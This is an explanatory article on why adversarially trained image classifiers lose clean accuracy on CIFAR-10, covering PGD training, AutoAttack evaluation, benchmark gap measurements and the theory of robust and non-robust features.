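# Why adversarial defences lose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and whether the gap can be closed

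## What is an adversarial defence, and how is its accuracy measured?

An adversarial defence is a method of building or training a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its answer. Researchers have studied the problem most in image recognition. A neural network that classifies photographs almost without error will often mislabel one after someone shifts its pixel values by amounts that most people would not notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The best defences stop a large share of such attacks, but the defended networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, the small image collection the field usually uses for testing, this loss of accuracy averages about 7.6 percentage points relative to standard networks of the same or a similar design.

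### CIFAR-10 and the standard network

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the collection's home page). 50,000 images are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

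A convolutional network turns that list into ten scores, or logits, one per class. It slides small grids of adjustable weights (filters) across the picture. The early filters respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Standard training computes a loss on labelled images, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps over many passes through the training set.

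Krizhevsky's early convolutional network misclassified 11% of the test images, even with the help of randomly altered copies of the training pictures. Better designs soon cut that figure. The most important one here is the WideResNet, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, built from blocks that add their output to their input. In WideResNet-28-10, 28 is the depth in convolutional layers, and 10 is the width as a multiple of a basic network with 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three groups of blocks. WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million weights and misclassified 4.17% of the test images after training on pictures altered only by random flips and shifted crops.

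### What the attacker may do

No defence can withstand arbitrary changes, since an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into one of a truck. Every claim of robustness therefore comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and how much they may change the image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255 in the ℓ∞ measure, which means that no single value in the image may change by more than 8/255.

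The fraction comes from software that rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. In the original units it means eight steps, so a pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The attacker can simultaneously shift the pixel's green and blue values, and all the values of every other pixel, by up to the same amount. One such shift barely changes the logits, but 3,072 shifts that all push towards the same wrong class can change them a lot.

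The other common measure, ℓ2, is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A change of 8/255 to every value has a length of about 1.74, so an ℓ2 attacker who spreads the budget evenly can change each value by only about 2.3/255. The attacker could instead change a single value by half its range. Croce and colleagues note that researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should stay the same, an assumption that fails for some images at 8/255.

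A standard network has no resistance to attacks at this budget. In the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, a standard WideResNet-28-10 correctly classifies 94.78% of the unmodified test images and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

### Adversarial training, step by step

Some defences clean up the image before classification, and others try to detect suspicious inputs. The most widely studied family, adversarial training, attacks the network while it is still learning. Its modern form goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a single objective:

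$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with correct label y, D for the distribution the images come from, S for the set of changes within the budget, and L for the loss. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the permitted change δ that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images. Without the inner maximisation, this is standard training.

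Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each training image, PGD works as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the budget, by moving every pixel value by a random amount of at most 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights. For each pixel value this gives the direction, up or down, that raises the loss. Move every value one small step, typically 2/255, in that direction.
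3. Clip any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat the second and third steps about ten times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, keeping the original label.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the clipping, each pass through the second and third steps is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

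The budget is 16/255 wide, or eight steps of 2/255, so ten steps can move a pixel value from one edge to the other. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of that size in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

This recipe could go wrong in two ways. First, PGD only climbs locally, and the loss around an image has many separate peaks, so the attack might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based search rarely misses a much higher peak, though, as they acknowledge, it cannot exclude an isolated one. Second, the weight update treats the perturbed image as fixed, even though changing the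 weights also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the update still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the attack has found the true maximum. Neural networks are not quite smooth and PGD is not quite exact, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The procedure takes much more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary training step computes one gradient per image, and ten PGD steps add ten more. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate in *Fast is better than free* that an attack of N steps makes training about N times slower. Bartoldson and colleagues made a more detailed count, in units of one forward pass through the network. Ordinary training takes about three units per image, one to compute the answer and two to compute the gradient for the weights. Their ten PGD steps take about 20,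 and the remaining operations, including those for TRADES, a training objective that also uses the clean image, bring the total to 27, nine times the ordinary amount. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that training a WideResNet with the seven-step version took about four days on a single Titan X graphics card.

Training with attacks that take less computation can work, but it can also fail badly. Wong and colleagues trained a network with a single large gradient step per image, taken from a random start, and reached about 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes of training. Without the random start, the network still classified 85.18% of clean images correctly but scored 0.00% against PGD, because it had learned to withstand only the one-step attack used in training.

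### Counting correct answers

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each image within the budget. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet-94-16, correctly classifies 9,368 of 10,000 unmodified test images, a clean accuracy of 93.68%. After the attack, it still classifies 7,371 correctly, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Of the 2,629 failures, 632 are images the model misclassified before the attack, and 1,997 are images the attack caused it to misclassify. Leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

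The clean-accuracy gap is the robust model's accuracy on unmodified images minus a standard model's accuracy on the same images. The gap can be calculated without attacks, but attacks are needed to test whether the model is actually robust, which is harder to measure.

### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network against attacks of increasing strength. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Robust accuracy is defined over every perturbation within the budget, but any test tries only some of them. The failures a test finds are real, but a better search might find more, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

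Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer, but this bound is often far below the network's actual robust accuracy. Most research on CIFAR-10 therefore relies on attacks, and the quality of its evidence depends on the quality of those attacks.

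For several years authors chose and tuned their own attacks, with predictable results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed replacement, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
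- the same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and makes up to 5,000 random trial changes per image.

The second loss repairs a weakness in ordinary PGD. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has nothing to follow. Multiplying all ten logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the network's answers. Croce and Hein's loss for a correctly classified image is

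$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the highest, second-highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged. (The version aimed at particular classes modifies the formula slightly.) The difference can be huge. Against a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% clean accuracy, the attack with the usual loss left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, and the attack with the new loss left 41.16%.

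An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. In practice, each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous one. A demonstration in the RobustBench software uses 50 images, of which a robust WideResNet-28-10 classifies 46 correctly before any attack. The first attack breaks 19 of these, and the second breaks one of the remaining 27. Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original authors had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. They presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

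RobustBench, the public leaderboard, builds on this test. Its maintainers fix the budget, run AutoAttack themselves, list clean and robust accuracy side by side, and note which models used extra training data. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool. Figures from elsewhere need checking, since even small cuts to the test raise the score. The evaluation in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and reduces the attack steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies are about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. For a recent modified WideResNet-94-16 called MeanSparse, Bunzel gives a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while RobustBench's own software page gives 73.10%. The higher figure would make it the most robust CIFAR-10 model on record, but the lower one puts it behind the model of Bartoldson and colleagues.

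A defence may also score well only because it defeats the particular attacks in a fixed test. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude from the leaderboard models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that make random choices while classifying, and models that run an optimisation procedure on each input. These features often make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. The software also prints a warning when Square Attack, which works without gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Gradient-based attacks have more information, so they should not do worse than Square Attack. A model by Xiao and colleagues prompted this warning. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%, but restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered this to 7.40%.

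For cases like this, the maintainers of RobustBench invite adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence, and record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Defences outside the leaderboard's rules, including many that purify or randomise the input, have no standard test, so the reliability of a claim about their robustness depends on the strength of the adaptive attack used to test them.

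## How much clean accuracy do robust CIFAR-10 models lose?

The WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. That is 5.82 percentage points below the best standard classifier in *VanillaBench* but only 1.10 points below the standard network on RobustBench's own list, so the size of the loss depends heavily on which standard network is used for comparison. Bunzel points out that papers on new defences rarely include a standard network. They compare their models with earlier robust models, so readers learn whether a defence has improved but not how much clean accuracy it loses.

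### Measuring the gap for 186 models

Bunzel's VanillaBench (July 2026) takes 186 robust models from RobustBench and subtracts a standard model's accuracy from the clean accuracy of each. The models are in four tracks: CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (98 models), CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (20), CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 8/255 (38) and ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255 (30). Bunzel trained no networks and took all the accuracies from leaderboards, published papers and code collections.

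There are three kinds of standard reference. The first is a set of statistics from Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark results: the accuracy of the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra training data. The second is the best result published up to the year the robust model appeared. The third is an architecture-matched baseline, which is the published accuracy of a standard network with the same design as the robust one. Where nobody had published that figure, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network, called a proxy.

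On the main CIFAR-10 track, at ℓ∞ 8/255, the robust models average 87.49% clean accuracy. That is 12.01 points below the best standard model and 11.41 points below the median one. Bunzel found architecture-matched baselines for 96 of the 98 models, and against these the mean gap shrinks to 7.59 points. For the 41 models with an exact match, it is 7.92 points. More than a third of the 12-point gap therefore comes from comparing robust models with standard models that have different, stronger architectures.

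These averages cover models from 2018 to 2024, and the recent ones have much higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard model. Recomputing that average from RobustBench's list gives the same figure. The ten include two mixed classifiers, which combine a robust network with a standard one and have clean accuracy above 95%. If models are ranked by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured, instead of by AutoAttack alone, the top ten still include those two, and the other eight average 93.09% clean accuracy.

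The extremes are less informative than the averages. The largest gap on the track, −54.77 points, belongs to a small five-layer network designed for provable robustness. The smallest gap among exact matches, −2.18 points, appears to belong to a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy, against a baseline of 93.02%. Its robust accuracy is 1.35%, so it gained almost no protection. Three other models on the list also have robust accuracies below 2%. Removing all four only lowers the mean clean accuracy from 87.49% to 87.33%, but any claim about the smallest loss needs to specify a minimum level of robustness.

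### One robust network, four baselines

The model of Bartoldson and colleagues shows how much the reference matters.

| Standard network | Clean accuracy | Errors in 10,000 images | Gap of the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, pre-trained on other images | 99.50% | 50 | −5.82 |
| WideResNet-28-10, original paper | 96.00% | 400 | −2.32 |
| WideResNet-40-8, the proxy | 95.34% | 466 | −1.66 |
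| WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench's copy | 94.78% | 522 | −1.10 |

The robust network misclassifies 632 clean images, more than twelve times as many as the first model in the table and about a fifth more than the last.

The 99.50% figure comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The model, ViT-H/14, is a vision transformer with 632 million weights. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, instead of relying on the sliding filters of a convolutional network. The researchers pre-trained the model on JFT, Google's in-house collection of 303 million labelled images, before training it on CIFAR-10. Bunzel's tables list 99.50% as the best result *without* extra data, which cannot be right for this model. That label comes from Papers with Code, and Bunzel warns that it may be unreliable. Dosovitskiy and colleagues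 also report 99.37% for a large convolutional ResNet pre-trained on the same collection, so convolutional networks can reach similar scores if they are large enough and trained on enough images.

Someone who can deploy any classifier can use the gap to 99.50% to see how much clean accuracy they would lose by choosing a robust one. The gap is a poor measure of the loss caused by adversarial training itself, because the two networks also differ in design, size and training data.

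The 95.34% proxy, by contrast, may be too low. It stands in for WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights, but it comes from WideResNet-40-8, which has only 35.7 million. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also normalised the images differently when they measured it, and under that method their WideResNet-28-10 scored 95.83% rather than 96.00%. Their WideResNet-40-10, which is slightly wider than the proxy and was trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), reached 96.2%. A standard WideResNet-94-16 might well beat the proxy too, in which case −1.66 understates the loss.

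Proxies supply 55 of the 96 matches on this track, and 94 of 184 across the whole study. They have little effect on the average. If all 55 used the 95.34% baseline, raising it to 96.00% would widen the mean gap from −7.59 to about −8.0 points, close to the −7.92 for exact matches. The same 0.66-point correction is large for the best models, whose gaps are only two or three points.

### Which comparison isolates the cost of robustness?

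A fair test would train one convolutional network twice on the same images, once normally and once adversarially, with equally careful tuning. VanillaBench comes closest with its exact matches, although its baselines come from different training recipes. For WideResNet-28-10, published standard accuracy ranges from 94.78% on RobustBench to 96.11% in the best version by Zagoruyko and Komodakis, who added dropout. That 1.33-point spread is wider than the smallest gap in the table above, so no existing comparison can measure the record model's loss of clean accuracy to within a point.

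The comparison is firmer for WideResNet-28-10 because so many groups have used it. RobustBench lists 19 robust versions, excluding one with zero robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy averages 89.4%, which is 6.6 points below the 96.00% in the original paper and 5.3 points below RobustBench's own standard copy. One of the two most robust versions, from 2023, has 67.31% robust accuracy and 92.44% clean accuracy, 3.56 points below the original paper. Another version has a higher clean accuracy of 93.69%, 2.31 points below the original paper, but a lower robust accuracy of 63.89%.

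These figures understate the loss in clean accuracy, because 16 of the 19 robust networks were trained on additional images, real or generated, while the standard baseline had only CIFAR-10's own training set. None of the other three exceeds 37% robust accuracy. The most robust network on the leaderboard trained without additional images is a WideResNet-34-20, with 86.10% clean and 58.09% robust accuracy. If a standard network of that design reaches about 96% clean accuracy, as similar ones do, the gap is roughly ten points.

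At 8/255, an ordinary convolutional network loses about ten points of clean accuracy when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and the best models trained with many more images lose between two and four. The smaller loss partly reflects the benefit of the added images, which might also improve a standard network. If they did, the gap would be wider.

### Errors in the benchmark

Some of VanillaBench's headline cases do not hold up when checked against the RobustBench leaderboard. Bunzel attributes the smallest gap to the best standard model, −4.27 points, to MixedNUTS, one of the two mixed classifiers. RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 95.19% clean accuracy, which makes its gap −4.31. The −4.27 figure belongs to the other mixed classifier, Adaptive Smoothing, which has 95.23%. Adaptive Smoothing also seems to account for the smallest architecture-matched gap, −0.11 points, which is exactly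 the difference between its accuracy and the proxy baseline's 95.34%. But the two are poorly matched, because Adaptive Smoothing contains a ResNet-152, a WideResNet-70-16 and a third network that mixes them, while the baseline is a single, much smaller WideResNet.

The year-matched reference also understates the best standard accuracy available in 2018. It gives 93.57%, although Zagoruyko and Komodakis had reported 96.00% with a WideResNet two years earlier. Important models may be missing from the Papers with Code list because it has only 20 to 22 entries for each CIFAR dataset and its operators have trimmed it. The error affects one robust model, Mądry and colleagues' network, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. Its gap is −6.43 points against the listed figure and −8.86 against the WideResNet.

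Several figure captions also contradict the tables. One states that every CIFAR-10 model has clean accuracy below 64%, although the mean is 87.49%. Another states that the highest robust accuracy is 64% on a track where the leading models exceed 70%. The captions are almost certainly wrong, because the tables match the leaderboard on these points.

### Current standings and newer models

In April 2026 the newest entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list still dated from 2024. Leaving aside models with little robustness, the two mixed classifiers have the highest clean accuracy. Next come several models close together, with very different levels of protection:

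| Model | Clean accuracy | Lowest measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Smoothing (mixed) | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS (mixed) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2023 | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |

The WideResNet-28-10 and the record model differ by one image in 10,000 on clean accuracy, but by almost ten points on robust accuracy. Both measures have also risen over time. The network Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, so the record model is 6.5 points higher on clean accuracy and nearly 30 points higher on robust accuracy. Robustness can therefore rise without lowering clean accuracy when the network and its training data change too. The leaderboard alone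 cannot show how the two would trade off if everything else were held fixed.

A stronger result from 2025 is missing from the list. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a transformer, ViT-L/2, with 50 million generated images. It reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than the model of Bartoldson and colleagues. It makes 424 errors on clean images, compared with 400 for the standard WideResNet-28-10 of the original paper, and its clean accuracy is almost one percentage point higher than that of RobustBench's standard copy.

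The gap has therefore nearly closed when measured against a familiar convolutional network. But the matched baseline for this model is a standard ViT-L/2 trained on the same real and generated images, which Wu and colleagues do not report. The similar ViT-L/16 of Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored 99.42%, but its training used 303 million real images. If extra real images help a standard model more than generated ones do, which is likely but untested here, the robust transformer loses less clean accuracy than the 3.66 points separating it from the ViT-L/16.

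### Smaller budgets, more classes and larger images

The other tracks show how far the CIFAR-10 figures generalise. The gaps are Bunzel's means, in percentage points, with the number of exact matches in brackets.

| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched baseline | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
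| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, the gap is about half as large, as expected with a weaker attacker. Bunzel reports one model on this track that beats its matched baseline, by 0.40 points, but a copy of RobustBench's model list on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of research software, shows three. They are versions of WideResNet-70-16 with clean accuracies of 95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%, all above the 95.34% proxy. None reaches the 96.00% of the standard WideResNet-28-10. The best exact match is a robust WideResNet-28-10 with 95.16% clean and 83.68% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 0.84 points below the standard version's. The ViT-L/2 that Wu and colleagues trained for this budget reaches 97.00% clean accuracy,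 higher than any of the standard WideResNets discussed here.

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but 100 classes, and its matched gap of −17.47 points is based on a mistake. Bunzel places the track's top model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's score on *CIFAR-10*. Zagoruyko and Komodakis published no CIFAR-100 result for that network. Their WideResNet-28-10 scored 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the top model's gap −5.62 points. Using 80.75% for all 28 proxy matches on the track would make the mean gap about −13.2 points, close to the −13.96 for exact matches.

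Robust models lose more points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the loss is smaller relative to the errors a standard network already makes. RobustBench lists one 2024 training method on both datasets with a WideResNet-28-10. Compared with a standard network, its clean error rises from 4.00% to 7.84% on CIFAR-10, nearly double, and from 19.25% to 26.15% on CIFAR-100, an increase of about a third. Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 82.45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, above the standard WideResNet-28-10's 80.75%, but its robust accuracy is only 44.07%.

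ImageNet has 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its ℓ∞ budget is half that of CIFAR-10, so the gaps on the two datasets are not directly comparable. Bunzel counts all 30 matches as exact, although some of the robust networks have redesigned input layers and their standard counterparts do not. For standard ImageNet networks, Bunzel also used accuracies from the original training recipes rather than from newer, improved ones, which makes the gap smaller.

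On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 listed at Ecosyste.ms has 76.52% clean accuracy. The most robust ResNet-50 on the list has 64.02%, which is 12.50 points lower, and its robust accuracy is 34.96%. Swin-L, a much larger transformer, has 78.92% clean and 59.56% robust accuracy on the same list. So on ImageNet, as on CIFAR-10, a robust network can beat a standard one on clean images if it is also a better network.

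## Does robustness require giving up useful features?

Comparing a robust network with a standard network of a different design does not show whether robustness itself lowers accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) removed the difference in design by training the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. Standard training gave 92.20% clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave 89.64% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255, so each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubled the loss in accuracy. They argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the most accurate classifiers use patterns that an attacker can reverse and a robust classifier cannot rely on them. They proved that this happens in an artificial dataset.

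### A dataset where the loss is certain

Each example in the dataset has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature, x₁, matches the label with probability p. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. In this example, p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d. If d is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, then η is about 0.054, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time.

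Together, the weak features predict the label much better than the strong feature does. Their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, which puts the mean three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is about 0.11 in this example, can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature and move its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but it gives up almost five points of clean accuracy.

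No cleverer classifier avoids this choice. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches.

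The proof depends on two kinds of example that no classifier can tell apart. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature has the wrong sign, and a classifier can get these right only by following the weak features instead. In the other 95%, the strong feature is right, but the attacker can reverse the weak ones. The attacked examples then have exactly the same distribution as clean examples from the 5% with the opposite label, so any answer that is correct for one is wrong for the other. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can fail on at most a fifth of the 5%. It can therefore be correct on at most a fifth of the attacked 95%, which is 19% of all examples.

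More data would not help, since the same limit applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution. Ordinary training also does not find the robust solution by itself. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for slightly larger η, a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of the same classifier removes all weight from the weak features and gives clean and robust accuracies of p.

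A similar pattern appears in real images of handwritten digits when linear classifiers separate fives from sevens. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, a pixel is useful only if its correlation with the label exceeds roughly the perturbation budget. The standard classifier gave weight to even very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one ignored everything below a threshold. When standard training began with only the most correlated pixels and less correlated ones were then added, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. In CIFAR-10, however, a cat may appear anywhere in the picture, so the useful features are combinations of pixels that researchers can't simply list and remove.

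### Fragile features in CIFAR-10

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found an indirect way to separate robust features from fragile ones. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst permitted perturbation:

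$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. The weak features of the artificial dataset are non-robust, since an attack changes their correlation from η to −η.

To build a training set containing mainly robust features, Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last layer before the logits holds the features this network uses. For each training image, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its values in that layer nearly matched the original's. They gave the new image the original's label. Features that the robust network ignores should then be unrelated to the label, because they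 come from the randomly chosen image. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network and called the result the non-robust training set.

They then trained new networks on both sets without any attacks and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
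| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust set produced a network with considerable robustness, without any attacked images in its training data. Vulnerability therefore depends on the features available in the data as well as the training method. A version of the robust set that started from random noise gave similar results, and its robust accuracy at the smaller budget held up against PGD with up to 2,500 steps.

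The researchers built two further training sets to test whether fragile features are useful by themselves. They perturbed each training image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. In one set they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". To a person, nearly all the labels in both sets are wrong, and only the perturbations connect the images to their labels.

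Networks trained on these mislabelled pictures still learned to classify ordinary ones. They correctly classified 63.3% of the original test images after training on the random set and 43.7% after training on the shifted set, compared with 10% for guessing. The shifted set gives cleaner evidence. In the random set, the attack may also have nudged some robust features towards the new label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh showing that this could explain a small part of the accuracy. In the shifted set, the robust features point to the wrong answer, so a network that had learned from visible shapes would call cats "deer". Only 16.2% of the network's answers matched the shifted labels. When the perturbations came from a robust network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% of answers matching the true labels and 65.5% matching the shifted ones.

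These fragile patterns occur in more than one network and dataset. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set, and those that scored best were also the most easily fooled by attacks computed on a ResNet-50, which suggests that different networks learn similar fragile features. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, networks trained on the random and shifted sets reached 87.9% and 64.4% accuracy, respectively. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images.

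Later work has questioned how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that a 2023 critique found they help only under supervised training, where the network learns from labels. This weakens the idea that they are real properties of objects, but it has little bearing on the clean-accuracy gap, because the classifiers in question are trained with labels.

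*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies adversarial examples that do not use predictive features and instead exploit flaws in the network's decision boundary, which the paper calls adversarial bugs. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted in 2019 that such examples could exist. Fixing these bugs need not remove useful features, so this part of robustness might not reduce clean accuracy.

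### Does the theorem apply to photographs?

The theorem requires more than useful fragile features to apply to CIFAR-10. Some real photographs of cats would have to resemble dogs in every robust feature, so that only fragile patterns identified them as cats, and an attacker would have to be able to add those patterns to ordinary photographs of dogs. An attacked photograph of a dog would then be indistinguishable from a photograph of an unusual cat, and no classifier could label both correctly.

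The relabelling experiments show that attackers can add fragile patterns that work as evidence for another class, but not that the unusual cats exist. In the artificial dataset, the equivalent of those cats exists when p = 0.95 but not when p = 1. At p = 1 the strong feature is always right, so the limit on robust accuracy disappears and a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The weak features would still be predictive, though, so a standard network might still use them and an experiment with mislabelled images could still succeed.

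Fragile features can explain why standard networks are vulnerable without implying that robust ones must be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues themselves show this with a two-dimensional example in which many boundaries separate the two classes perfectly. Standard training produces a boundary that depends on a fragile feature, while adversarial training produces one that doesn't depend on it and makes no errors on clean or attacked points.

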